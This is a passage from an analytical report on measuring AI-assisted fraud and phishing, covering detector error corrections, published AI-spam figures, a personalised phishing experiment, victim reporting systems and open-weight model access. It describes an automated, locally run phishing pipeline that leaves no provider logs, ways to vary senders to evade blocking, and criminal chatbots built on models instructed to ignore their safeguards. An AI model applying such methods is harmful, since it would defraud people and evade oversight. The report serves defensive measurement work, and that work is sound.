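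The difference between the two kinds of mail makes sense, because spam depends on volume and a model can produce many versions of one advertisement. Business email compromise needs only a few well-chosen words to one person in the finance department, and a fraudster who speaks the language can write those unaided. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* also reports that the machine-written emails were more formal and had fewer grammatical errors, but conveyed no more urgency than the others. Some were reworded copies of one another, which suggests that attackers were testing which wording got past filters or drew more clicks. Hao told Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that attackers were mainly improving the quality of their emails and had kept their old strategies.

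The study is limited because all the mail came from one company and most recipients were in countries where English is widely spoken. CybersecAsia's *Fraudsters and cybercriminals tap AI for more sophisticated spam and BEC attacks* (2025) objects that AI writing tools existed before ChatGPT, so the method may overstate the growth. That would matter if spammers were already commonly using such tools in 2022. But the April 2025 figure would then be too low, because if some of the 2022 emails were machine-written, the detectors' false-positive rates are lower than they seemed, and a correction based on the higher rates subtracts too much.

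Hao and colleagues measured the share of emails written by models, which can differ greatly from the share of campaigns that use them. If one operator uses a model to write and send 510 reworded advertisements, and 49 others each send 10 emails written by hand, models have written 51% of the emails, but only 2% of the operators have used one.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

The formula that estimated the number of scam accounts also works for shares of email. Let *p* be the flagged share, *t* the true share, *s* the detector's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. The detector correctly flags a share *st* of all emails and wrongly flags *f*(1 − *t*), so

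*p* = *st* + *f*(1 − *t*)

and solving for *t* gives

*t* = (*p* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If it flags 54% of spam, the true share is 0.49 / 0.85, or about 58%. If it flags 8% of business email compromise, the true share is 0.03 / 0.85, or 3.5%. The table shows how these estimates change if one of the detector's rates differs from what the analyst believed. The numbers are illustrative and do not describe Hao and colleagues' detectors.

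| Flagged share | Sensitivity 90%, false positives 5% | Sensitivity 90%, false positives 7% | Sensitivity 70%, false positives 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 58% | 57% | 75% |
| 8% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 4.6% |

When machine-written mail is common, the estimate depends heavily on the detector's sensitivity and very little on its false-positive rate. When such mail is rare, adding two percentage points to the false-positive rate removes two thirds of the estimate. A reported figure of "8% of attacks use AI" could therefore be almost entirely error. If the detector flagged 4%, the formula would return a negative number, which would mean that one of the rates is wrong.

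A larger sample reduces random error but does not correct for a wrong false-positive rate. With a sample of 1,000 emails, chance alone puts the 3.5% estimate anywhere between about 1.5% and 5.5%. With a million emails, that uncertainty almost vanishes, but if the false-positive rate is really 7%, the estimate is still three times too high.

An analyst who does not know the detector's sensitivity can get a lower bound on the true share by assuming it is 100%. With a flagged share of 54% and a false-positive rate of 5%, the lower bound is 0.49 / 0.95, or 52%, and any lower sensitivity would raise the figure. Estimates of change are more reliable than estimates of the level, as long as the detector's rates stay constant. If the flagged share goes from 8% to 10%, the true share has risen by about 2.4 points whether the false-positive rate is 5% or 7%.

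The rates do not stay constant, however. People who use chatbots every day may begin to write like them, which would push the false-positive rate above its 2022 level. Sensitivity falls as models improve. Wescott cites a proof by Sadasivan and colleagues that, for any detector, *s* − *f* cannot exceed the total variation distance between machine and human text, which measures how much two distributions differ on a scale from 0 to 1. As models write more like people, the denominator of the correction shrinks towards zero and the estimate becomes useless.

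A detector that becomes less sensitive to newer models can produce misleading estimates. Suppose the true share of machine-written spam stays at 58% while a new generation of models cuts the detector's sensitivity from 90% to 60%. The detector now flags about 37% of spam. An analyst who still assumes 90% sensitivity will calculate that the true share has fallen from 58% to 37%, and may conclude that spammers are giving up on AI. To avoid this, the analyst would have to test the detector on emails written by each new generation of models, including the open-weight ones that spammers are likely to use.

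### Why published figures disagree

The figures newer than those of Hao and colleagues come from companies that sell email security or staff training, and their methods are weaker.

*Phishing Trends Report (Updated for 2026)* (Baker and Cartier, 2026) uses data from Hoxhunt, a company whose users practise on simulated phishing and report real phishing. Hoxhunt's analysts checked samples of reported emails, and the pages they linked to, for signs of AI. They found such signs in 4% of the emails in November 2025, 56% in December and 40% in January 2026. The signs included rounded buttons, emojis, polished grammar, coloured boxes with a thick left border, and neatly labelled sections in the HTML.

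| Source | Mail examined | How the source judged AI use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hao and colleagues | Spam that Barracuda detected, April 2025 | Detector tested on pre-ChatGPT mail | At least 51% |
| Hao and colleagues | Business email compromise that Barracuda detected, April 2025 | Detector tested on pre-ChatGPT mail | At least 14% |
| VIPRE | Business email compromise, third quarter of 2025 | No method given | 57% |
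| Baker and Cartier | Phishing that passed filters and that users reported, November 2025 to January 2026 | Visible signs and HTML | 4%, 56%, 40% |

VIPRE's 57% is four times Hao and colleagues' figure for the same type of fraud a few months earlier. Some of the gap could be real growth, and some could come from differences in language, because 17% of VIPRE's samples were not in English and fraudsters have more use for a model when writing in a language they don't speak. But VIPRE does not explain how it identified AI-written emails, so nobody can apply the correction to its figure, which makes it weak evidence of growth.

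The Hoxhunt series needs a different explanation, because attackers in general are unlikely to have gone from hardly using AI to mostly using it within a month, and then partly gone back. Baker and Cartier noticed that many of the December emails came from generic templates impersonating a range of organisations. A few large campaigns, or one popular phishing kit with rounded buttons, could account for most of the jump. They also say that the November sample was smaller than the others, and they give no false-positive rate. Human-made phishing that copies a legitimate newsletter would count as AI-assisted, since those newsletters also have rounded buttons and emojis.

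Figures also change as companies repeat them. Group-IB writes that about 50% of phishing emails in late 2025 contained AI-generated content, and credits Hoxhunt. But Hoxhunt's high figure covered only one month and counted emails with signs of possible AI use. Its figure for November was 4%. *SoK* (2025), an academic review of AI-written phishing, cites a figure of 82% from the training company KnowBe4. ITPro's *'AI-generated phishing became the baseline' for hackers last year* covers a report by the software company Kaseya that quotes 83% from unnamed industry research. This may be KnowBe4's figure after rounding, so readers who see both may think that two studies agree.

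### Mail that the filter has already judged

The estimates in the table would have another problem even with a perfect detector, because a filter had already sorted the mail. Hao and colleagues studied mail that a filter caught, and Baker and Cartier studied mail that filters let through.

Suppose operators send 1,000 phishing emails, 300 of them written by models, and a filter stops 95% of the human-written emails but only 80% of the machine-written ones. The filter catches 665 human-written and 240 machine-written emails, so an analyst who studies the caught emails finds that 27% are machine-written. The remaining 35 human-written and 60 machine-written emails reach inboxes, so an analyst who studies delivered mail finds that 63% are machine-written. The true share is 30%. Neither analyst has made a mistake, and both figures will change if the filter gets better or worse at catching machine-written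 mail, even if operators send the same emails.

Spam also includes more than crime. VIPRE classed 60% of its spam in the third quarter of 2025 as commercial, mostly unsolicited sales pitches, and 38% as phishing, scams or malware. If Barracuda's spam has a similar mix, much of the 51% that was machine-written may be advertising from real companies. The 14% figure for business email compromise drew less attention but is more relevant to misuse, because every true case is attempted fraud.

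Honest senders also use language models. Barracuda's *The email Turing Test* (2024) notes that a model can help someone writing in a second language avoid embarrassing mistakes or strike the right business tone. Suppose 1 email in 100 is malicious, and models write half of the malicious emails and 40% of the honest ones. Learning that a model wrote an email would then raise the probability that it is malicious from 1% to 1.25%.

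A filter that treats AI style as a warning would mostly flag legitimate senders, such as people who use AI to help them write in a second language. Teesside University's *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* tested three services with 63 phishing emails written by OpenAI's GPT-4. Yahoo blocked 90% of them, while Gmail let 86% through and Outlook 96%. But Yahoo also flagged 58–66% of the legitimate AI-written emails, so it did not distinguish the two kinds very well. The test was small, and Yahoo may have been reacting to the unfamiliar senders more than to the prose.

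Signs of AI are more useful when there is already another reason for suspicion. Wescott's search rule matches an email only if it has at least two of ten such signs and a classifier judges that it is trying to steal a password. He also describes a phishing campaign whose attached file contained code that looked machine-made, with long-winded names and needless structure. Microsoft detected the campaign in August 2025 through ordinary signals, including a sender address that matched the recipient's and a suspicious redirect.

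### The 7,700-participant experiment

AI-text detectors assess whether AI wrote an email, but the content may matter more to the recipient. The best evidence comes from *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, presented at USENIX Security in August 2026. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues sent phishing emails to 7,741 employees of the Technical University of Braunschweig as part of the university's regular security training.

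Their method simulated an attacker who had only a list of email addresses. They searched the web for each address and downloaded the first five pages. A small model extracted the information about that person, and a second model turned it into a short profile. A third picked a plausible sender from a set of invented identities, such as a conference organiser, and wrote the email. They ran all three models on their own hardware, so no provider had a record of the work. Each email took about 45 seconds and cost about $0.03.

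The researchers found public information on 4,010 people. Of these, 3,310 received an email that the models had personalised, and 100 received one written by a researcher, who had the same kind of information and seven minutes per person. Everyone else got either a generic password notice based on the university's earlier training or a generic survey invitation written by a model. The links led to a page about phishing. The university's spam filter let all the emails through so that the experiment would measure people's responses and not the filter's performance.

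Of the delivered generic emails, 4.1% of the human-written ones and 3.7% of the machine-written ones drew a click, so authorship made little difference. Emails personalised by the models drew clicks from 10.4% of recipients. (Czybik and colleagues give 10.0%, the share of emails sent.) The researcher's personalised emails had the highest click rate, 24.2%, but only 99 were delivered, so the true rate could be from about 17% to 34%.

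Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by a model almost triples the click rate. That is probably too high, because only people with public information about them could receive a personalised email, while most of the generic emails went to people without any. A few hundred people with public information received generic emails as a control, and about 6% of them clicked, compared with 10.4% for personalised emails. This fairer comparison gives a bit under twice as many clicks. The emails also differed in topic, and some of the remaining gap may be because conference invitations are more tempting than password notices.

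Only 6.3% of the people with the most public information clicked on a personalised email, compared with more than 12% of those with less. Czybik and colleagues suggest that models given a long profile paraphrased it and lost the concrete details that make an email convincing. Their evidence for this is thin, since the emails reused nearly the same share of words from the long profiles (17%) as from the shorter ones (18%). People with long public profiles may instead receive more unsolicited invitations and have learned to ignore them.

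The gap between the models and the researcher shows that who writes an email can still matter when the writer has personal details to use. The gap may not last, because the largest model had 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest open-weight models of late 2026. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate* (2026), a study with 101 participants, emails that AI had personalised without human help did as well as emails by human experts, with 54% of recipients clicking on each, compared with 12% for ordinary spam. The groups were small and the participants were volunteers, so the exact rates mean little outside that study. Czybik and colleagues' 10.4% is also probably lower than other workplaces would see, because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming.

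The share of email written by AI is therefore a poor measure of danger. A detector would put the survey invitation and the personalised emails in the same class, although people clicked on the personalised ones much more often. Czybik and colleagues quote a Barracuda estimate that targeted phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but accounts for 66% of data breaches. Even if that estimate is rough, a large change in targeted phishing could leave the share of AI-written email almost unchanged.

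Personalisation also weakens the platform's best tool, comparing mailboxes. A platform can easily group a thousand copies of the Larkfield notice, but a thousand emails about each recipient's own work have little text in common. The university's commercial filter flagged only 1 of the 3,949 emails that Czybik and colleagues exposed to it. The emails did share a small set of domains and invented senders, and once someone had noticed the campaign, the senders' names alone would have been enough to block it.

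An operator could avoid that by using a new domain for every target, but at around $10 each, the domains would cost more than 300 times as much as the emails. Free email accounts are a cheaper way to vary the sender, and Baker and Cartier found that 20% of malicious emails in 2025 came from gmail.com addresses. The email company can then have records of both the sender and the recipients, because the operator had to sign up for the accounts.

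## What victims and their reports can show

An email platform may record that a Larkfield Bank customer clicked a link in a fake notice, but not that she typed in her password, lost £3,000 and was too embarrassed to tell her family. Scams often move from one service to another, and apart from the scammer, the victim may be the only person who sees every step. The City of London Police, the UK's lead force for fraud, describe one such case in their assessment of 2025–26. A victim saw a social media video in which a celebrity appeared to recommend an investment, paid in, and then saw apparent profits on a trading platform that encouraged further payments. The social media company had the video and the bank had the payments, but neither would have seen the false profits.

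Victims can also describe harm that no log records. The Crime Survey for England and Wales interviews a sample of people face to face about crimes they experienced in the previous year. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) publishes the results, and its *Fraud and computer misuse in England and Wales* (2026) covers the year to March 2025. Victims said that 71% of fraud incidents affected them emotionally, mostly by causing annoyance or anger, and 13% left them with shame, embarrassment or self-blame. Of the incidents that cost the victim money, 70% cost less than £250 and 1% cost £10,000 or more.

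### Where people complain

In the United States, victims of online crime can complain to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, known as IC3. If a complaint arrives quickly, the FBI can sometimes freeze the stolen money. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts complaints rather than campaigns, so one campaign may appear hundreds of times or not at all. Some people also file twice. The report assigns each complaint only one crime type. Phishing is the most common, with 191,561 complaints, but it accounts for only $216 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. This is probably partly because a complaint goes under another heading when a phishing email leads to a stolen identity or a diverted company payment.

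The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, runs a broader database called the Consumer Sentinel Network, which takes reports from consumers, police forces, companies and non-profit organisations. Reported fraud losses rose by about 25% in 2025, according to the FTC. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* quotes an FTC official who attributed the rise partly to more people reporting losses of $100,000 or more. But the database also gained 70 data sources that year, including communications platforms, according to the FTC's *Consumer Sentinel Network News* (2026), and these may have added to the total.

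Adding the FBI and FTC totals would count some losses twice, because a victim can complain to both and the FTC's Sentinel database also takes reports from federal agencies. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre combines reports to five organisations in *Targeting scams*, which gives totals of 481,523 reports and A$2.18 billion in losses for 2025.

The UK's Report Fraud service replaced Action Fraud in December 2025. It takes reports from the public and referrals from two industry bodies, Cifas and UK Finance. In the year to June 2026, UK Finance's referrals rose by 79% to about a million. The ONS report *Crime in England and Wales* (2026) attributes this rise mainly to more engagement with UK Finance's member banks. Direct reports from the public rose by 15%, partly because of improvements to the reporting system.

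UK Finance also publishes the banks' own figures. Its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) counts each defrauded card or account as a case, so a person who loses money from two cards is two cases. It leaves out failed attempts. It also separates unauthorised fraud, where someone else makes the payment, from authorised fraud, where the scammer tricks the customer into making it. The same Larkfield campaign would go into the unauthorised table if the operator logged in with a stolen password, and into the authorised table if the operator phoned the customer and persuaded her to move the money herself.

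Banks hear about far more fraud than the police do, probably because banks can give the money back. ONS found that victims got a full refund in 70% of the incidents that cost them money.

| Reporting channel | Latest annual figures | AI-related reports | Rule for counting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI (IC3) | 2025: 1,008,597 complaints, $20.9 billion lost | 22,364, with $893 million lost | The complaint refers to AI |
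| FTC (Consumer Sentinel) | 2025: 3 million fraud reports, $15.9 billion lost | No count in the headline figures | None |
| City of London Police (Report Fraud) | Year to June 2026: 348,944 fraud offences reported directly | 956 in 2025–26, with £9.6 million lost | The victim identified AI as a factor |
| UK Finance (banks) | 2025: 4.06 million cases, £1.28 billion lost | No count | None |

The FTC gave its totals to Congress in March 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's *FTC testifies before Congress on fraud prevention and consumer protection* (2026).

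### What counts as an AI complaint

The FBI began publishing an AI count with its 2025 figures. Its AI label covers 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses, but it means only that the complaint mentions AI. A complaint about a fake "AI trading" fund would probably get the label even if people wrote every message, while a complaint about an email written by a language model would not if the victim never suspected AI. Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses, and some of those losses may come from schemes that merely advertised AI.

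Only 803 of the 191,561 phishing complaints (0.4%) mention AI, as do 135 of the 24,768 complaints about business email compromise (0.5%). Hao and colleagues estimate that machines wrote at least 14% of business email compromise emails. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because theirs is a share of emails that a filter caught, not of complaints. Still, a gap this wide is consistent with victims rarely noticing that a model wrote the text. For example, an accounts clerk who receives a polite request to change a supplier's bank details has no way to tell whether a model wrote it.

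Victims are more likely to notice AI when it imitates a face or a voice, and even then they may be guessing. The FBI received reports of more than $5 million in losses to "distress" scams, in which a caller sounds like a relative in trouble. A father who sends money and then reaches his daughter knows the caller was not her, but not whether he heard a cloned voice or a stranger crying on a bad line. In the City of London Police's celebrity case, the victim learned about the AI from warnings found later.

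The FBI compares $632 million in AI-related investment losses with more than $8 billion in all investment losses, and concludes that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. That is probably true, but the comparison does not establish it, because the gap would look the same if most investment scammers did not use AI.

The number of UK reports that identify AI rose from 193 in 2024–25 to 956 in 2025–26. Fraudsters' use of AI has probably grown, but over the same period more people learned what a deepfake is, and the police replaced the reporting system. The 956 reports are about 0.3% of the annual total, compared with 2.2% for the FBI. The difference is more likely to come from different counting rules than from British fraudsters using AI far less than American ones.

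Banks do not count how often fraudsters use AI. Ruth Ray of UK Finance says in FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms* that AI makes investment scams easier by improving scammers' messages and letting them build convincing websites quickly. But UK Finance sorts authorised fraud into eight types, such as romance, purchase and invoice scams, and none of them refers to the tools the fraudster used. This is reasonable for banks, since a refund does not depend on whether AI wrote the message.

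### The people who never complain

The ONS estimates from the Crime Survey that people in England and Wales experienced 4.5 million frauds in the year to June 2026. Report Fraud received 348,944 reports directly, about one for every 13 incidents. The comparison is rough because the survey leaves out businesses, tourists and people living in care homes or student halls, while police figures can include them.

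One in 13 is also the wrong ratio for AI misuse, because most of these frauds involve no persuasion. In the survey for the year to March 2025, the offender had no contact with the victim in 79% of incidents. In a typical case, somebody may have used stolen card details and the bank refunded the money, so the victim had little reason to tell the police. The other 21% is about 880,000 of the 4.2 million incidents. Action Fraud recorded 299,046 offences that year. Even if all of those offences were among the 880,000, about two thirds of the 880,000 would have gone unreported, and the true proportion is probably higher.

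About 13% of the incidents with contact began with an email, which suggests roughly 115,000 email frauds in the year. This figure is probably too low, because someone who typed card details into a phishing page in March and found a strange payment in June may sincerely tell the interviewer that nobody had contacted them. A survey includes victims who did not complain, but they cannot report what they do not know, including whether the scammer used AI.

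Americans aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, but the FTC estimated their true losses at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, according to FOX 13's *FTC finds spike in reported losses from fraud among seniors*.

The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives one figure instead of a range. The campaign group explains in *The Scam Economy* that it multiplied the FBI's total by 7.1. Multiplying the FBI's $893 million in AI-related losses by the same number gives $6.3 billion.

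Such a multiplier is safe only if people with large and small losses are equally likely to complain. Suppose 1,000 people lose $100 each and 10 people lose $100,000 each, for a true total of $1.1 million. If one in 20 of the first group complains and half of the second group does, the police receive 55 complaints from 1,010 victims and record $505,000 in losses. Multiplying the recorded losses by the ratio of victims to complaints, about 18, gives $9.3 million, more than eight times the true total.

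Another problem with the $6.3 billion figure is that its multiplier adjusts for victims who did not complain, but not for those who complained without mentioning AI or who mentioned AI when the scammer had not used it.

### Reports that come late

The Larkfield customer may notice the missing money within hours, but victims of investment or romance scams sometimes take years to realise they have been defrauded. UK Finance records a loss when the bank confirms the fraud, and it warns that many of the cases logged in 2025 probably began some time earlier. This delay makes it harder to date changes in scammers' methods. A romance scam that began in 2023 and that the victim reported in 2025 appears in the 2025 figures but reflects the tools of 2023. Analysts can correct for this statistically if they know how long reports usually take.

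The same delay affects the UK's investment fraud figures. Police Professional's *Rising cost of investment fraud revealed* (2026) covers 34,673 reports in 2025, up 31% on the previous year, with reported losses of £879.8 million. It links part of the rise to when victims realise what has happened. UK Finance counted 14,893 investment scam cases in the same year, with losses of £221.5 million, about a quarter of the police total. Neither figure is wrong, because UK Finance counts only payments that customers authorised from accounts with its members, whereas victims can report to the police whatever they believe they lost, by any route.

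Handling a report also takes time. The City of London Police used to take an average of 37 days to review a report, decide whether to send it to a local force and update the victim, but cut this to five days in the first half of 2026. That is a large improvement for victims of long scams, but a typical phishing attack would be over within five days.

### News stories and social media posts

Some harm becomes public without any complaint, and several organisations record such cases. The OECD runs a monitor that uses language models to find AI incidents in international news and has catalogued more than 17,000. The AI Incident Database, run by the Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on people to submit reports from news, industry and academic sources and holds more than 1,600. Both mostly record what somebody thought worth publishing. A voice-cloning fraud against a large company is more likely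 to make the news than a pensioner's loss of £200 to a fake shop, so any trend in these databases partly reflects journalists' interest.

The monitor's entries can also overstate the research they describe. Its entry on Hao and colleagues' study is titled *AI Now Generates Majority of Global Spam and Malicious Emails*, but the study found a machine-written majority only in spam, and only in the spam that Barracuda caught. AI generated the entry's summary and the reasons for its classification, and the monitor carries a notice that its contents do not represent the OECD's official views.

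The entry also counts the finding as an incident, on the grounds that the emails had caused "realized harm". Hao and colleagues measured who wrote the emails but did not trace any victim or loss. The entry therefore has no victim, operator or date of attack, yet it adds one to the total, as a single deepfake fraud would. An analyst counting attacks would first have to remove entries based on studies.

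People describe harms on social media that they may never report to the police. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a Google model to pick out about 575,000 that discuss harm from AI. The model then summarised the posts and sorted the harms into 12 categories. The growing concerns included privacy and security breaches by AI agents and grief when a company discontinued an AI companion, neither of which fits easily on a fraud complaint form.

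To test the filter, two researchers checked 50 posts it had selected and 50 it had rejected. Of the selected posts, 70% were relevant, so about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts in the full selection may be irrelevant. Rowe and colleagues also report that the filter found 97% of the relevant posts, which is consistent with one missed post among the 50 rejected ones. That figure applies to a sample split evenly between selected and rejected posts, but in the full collection, rejected posts outnumber selected ones by up to nine to one. At that ratio, if the filter wrongly rejected one in 50 of the rejected posts, it found about 80% of the relevant posts. Because this estimate rests on a single missed post, the true figure could be anywhere from about 40% to 99%.

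The more serious limit for fraud is that Rowe and colleagues excluded posts that do not explicitly mention an AI tool, so they miss victims who describe a scam in detail without knowing that a model wrote the messages. They also warn that Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male, American and highly educated, whereas the largest losses reported to the FBI are among people over 60. The posts are better suited to discovering new kinds of harm than to counting cases.

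### Asking a chatbot whether it is a scam

Model providers receive some of the earliest evidence from victims and intended victims. OpenAI has seen people use ChatGPT to identify and avoid scams millions of times a month. They may paste in the message, with its link or telephone number, before they have lost anything, whereas people usually complain to the police after the money has gone.

OpenAI's ratio of up to three scam checks for every use by a scammer is harder to interpret. The case study that contains it does not explain how OpenAI made the estimate, or whether it counted messages, conversations or people. That choice can change the ratio greatly. Suppose a scammer asks ChatGPT for one text message about an unpaid road toll and sends it to 10,000 phones. If three recipients ask ChatGPT about it, the ratio is three to one in favour of protection, although the other 9,997 received no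 help. In a romance scam, the scammer might ask for 300 replies to a single target who asks for advice once. Counted by message, the ratio would be 300 to one in the scammer's favour.

The ratio also compares uses of only one company's product, so it can improve while fraud gets worse. If half the scammers move to an open-weight model, ChatGPT's scam use falls and the ratio rises, but the same number of messages may still reach inboxes. The ratio also rises when cautious people start using ChatGPT, or when a television programme tells viewers to check suspicious texts. Neither the ratio nor the monthly total shows how many people took the advice, or how many of the messages they asked about were genuine. OpenAI gives an example in which its own investigator used ChatGPT to identify a scam text, which shows the feature working but not that it protected a victim.

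The questions would be more useful as a warning system if the provider grouped them by message. It could label a message a suspected scam when one user asks about it, a probable scam when several unconnected users paste the same link or wording, and a confirmed scam when an investigator finds that the link leads to a false login page. A weekly count of confirmed messages per million active users would adjust for growth in the chatbot's popularity, and nobody would need to know whether AI wrote the messages. People who already trust the scammer have little reason to ask, so the count would probably detect bulk phishing much sooner than a long romance or investment scam.

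## What open-weight models and other gaps hide

The Larkfield operator left a record with a model provider only by choosing to use one. The same operator could download an open-weight model and write the notices at home, leaving no account, prompt log, payment or network address for anyone to examine. No model provider could then ban the operator or pass a lead to WhatsApp or the police. Anthropic can update its classifiers when it finds a new kind of misuse, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't find out what people do with copies on their own computers.

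Developers can build limits into an open-weight model only before they release it. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, measured how well Kimi K3.1 Pro could write working programs that exploit security flaws. It then deliberately reduced that ability before releasing the weights, according to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). Someone with enough computing power could retrain the model and perhaps recover some of the lost ability. Other models have fewer limits to remove. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received.

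### How far behind the open models are

The lag between open-weight and closed models is the time since a closed model first did as well as today's best open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put it at 93 days on 3 December 2026 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. Epoch AI, a research group, uses a different index of general ability and finds that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026.

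The lag is longer in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 that gap was six to ten months.

Some of the difference between these figures comes from timing. The lag grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model, then drops suddenly. Epoch AI published its cybersecurity estimate about a week before Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro. According to a Chinese commentary, *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis expected that one release to cut the gap on its index from 12 points to 3.

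For misuse, whether a model is good enough matters more than how far behind it is. Apart from one distillation case, all the operations in Anthropic's September report used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its most capable ones, and the company had disrupted them all by the end of August 2026. A lag of 93 days puts the best open-weight model level with the best closed models of about 1 September, so operators can now download something at least as good in general ability as what those groups were using. For hacking, they would get the abilities of a closed model from about March or April, which is still a serious tool. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could take security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, and turn them into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each.

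Phishing needs much less, as Czybik and colleagues showed with models of no more than 14 billion parameters. A lag of three months or even a year makes almost no difference to the Larkfield operator.

### Who might still see something

Larger models are harder to run privately. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026). Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up about 1.5 terabytes, more than the memory of a typical server with eight high-end AI processors. A model with 14 billion parameters, compressed the same way, takes up about 7 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. A phisher can therefore work entirely at home with a small model, but an intruder who wants the strongest open-weight model usually has to rent machines or pay a company that runs it, and either provider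 then has some record of the customer.

| How the operator reaches a model | Who can hold the prompts | Who can hold an account or payment record |
|---|---|---|
| Small model on the operator's own computer | The operator | Nobody |
| Large model on rented servers | The operator | The cloud company |
| Open-weight model run by a hosting company | The host | The host |
| Any model through a routing service | The router and the model provider | The router |
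| Closed model through an unofficial reseller | The reseller and the model provider | The reseller, while the provider has false details |
| Closed model with a stolen key | The model provider | The provider, but for the key's real owner |
| Model on a stranger's unprotected server | The server's owner, if it keeps logs | Nobody |

A company that hosts an open-weight model for customers is a full model provider even though it didn't develop the model, because it can keep prompts, score them with classifiers and close accounts. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in August 2026 that one host, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day. (A token is a word or part of a word.) If the Larkfield operator had a model write a million separate notices of 500 tokens each, they would make up one part in 80,000 of a single day's traffic, so the host would be unlikely to notice the volume.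 It would have to detect the misuse from the content or the account. Hosts also rarely publish threat reports like those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

Routing services let customers use models from many companies through one account. A router is well placed to see a campaign that someone has split across several model providers. If the dating-app studio had sent all its work through one router, the router would have held the persona chats, suggested replies and image requests together, while each provider saw only its own part. But providers may see only the router's account, in which case they depend on the router to identify the customer behind each request and can't link or ban that customer themselves.

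Unofficial resellers hold similar records and have little reason to help investigators. Anthropic found one reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed ordinary customers' requests with distillation traffic. Some resellers also save their customers' exchanges and sell them. Anthropic says the Chinese company SenseTime trained on exchanges bought from such sellers, and another Chinese company, MiniMax, set up its own reselling service through a shell company. A scammer's prompts may therefore remain in the training data of a company that isn't looking for fraud.

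Cloud companies know who rented a server, how they paid, and how hard its processors worked, but they don't normally inspect what customers run on it, so a server generating phishing emails looks much like one generating product descriptions. These records become useful once somebody has linked the server to an attack, for example because the operator also hosted the fake login page there. A payment company can sometimes connect the rental to the operator's other purchases, such as the domain and the bulk-mail account.

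Researchers can also scan the internet for unprotected servers. Some users of Ollama, a popular program for running open-weight models, leave it open to the whole internet by mistake. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 of these exposed computers in 130 countries. A scan can show which models people have installed, but not what they ask them. Criminals can also use an exposed server to run a model for free from somebody else's address, which would mislead an investigator who traced the traffic.

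If police seize the operator's computer, they may find the model, the saved prompts and the list of targets, which is more than any provider would have had. But seizures are too rare and come too late to support a count of misuse.

None of these choices changes the evidence that the email platform, the bank and the customer hold. When an operator leaves a monitored service, this recipient-side evidence may become the only evidence of the campaign.

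### What criminals actually use

Nobody has a reliable figure for the share of criminals who run open-weight models. Much of the evidence comes from the companies that run closed models, and they learn about the use of local models mainly when an operator uses both. Because the consultant in Mali had built his surveillance system with Claude, Anthropic knew that he had moved it to local models. An operator who had used only local models from the start would not appear in its reports.

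Sellers on criminal forums and on the messaging app Telegram advertise "uncensored" chatbots for writing phishing emails and malware. The best known, WormGPT, appeared in 2023, and its seller reportedly built it on GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two later products that used the WormGPT name. It found that one ran on xAI's commercial model Grok, with instructions that made it ignore its safeguards, and the other on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. In February 2026 Google reported that Xanthorox, which its seller advertised as a custom, privately hosted AI, actually relied on several third-party and commercial products, including Gemini.

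A seller's promise that a model is "uncensored" doesn't tell the buyer or an observer where the model runs. This matters for monitoring because a product that secretly depends on Gemini sends its customers' prompts to Google, which can shut down the accounts behind it. The prompts stay with the seller if the product runs on the seller's own servers.

Criminals also go to some trouble to get access to closed models. Anthropic describes associates of the extortion group ShinyHunters who stole AI keys from companies' software suppliers. One attacker used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The attackers could have downloaded an open-weight model for free instead of relying on a key that its owner could cancel at any moment, so they presumably thought the closed model was better or more convenient. A stolen key also costs the thief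 nothing to run, whereas a large open-weight model needs expensive hardware. For these reasons, a good deal of serious intrusion work probably still passes through monitored services. The reasons apply less to phishing, where a small local model is enough, and they weaken as the lag between open-weight and closed models shrinks.

### Fewer bans, more abuse

Suppose that in one year operators run 1,000 campaigns with the help of a model, 80% of them on monitored services. The providers catch half of those and ban the operators. The next year there are 1,200 campaigns, but only 50% are on monitored services because more operators have switched to their own models. The providers still catch half of the campaigns on monitored services. The table counts one ban for each campaign caught.

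| | Year one | Year two | Change |
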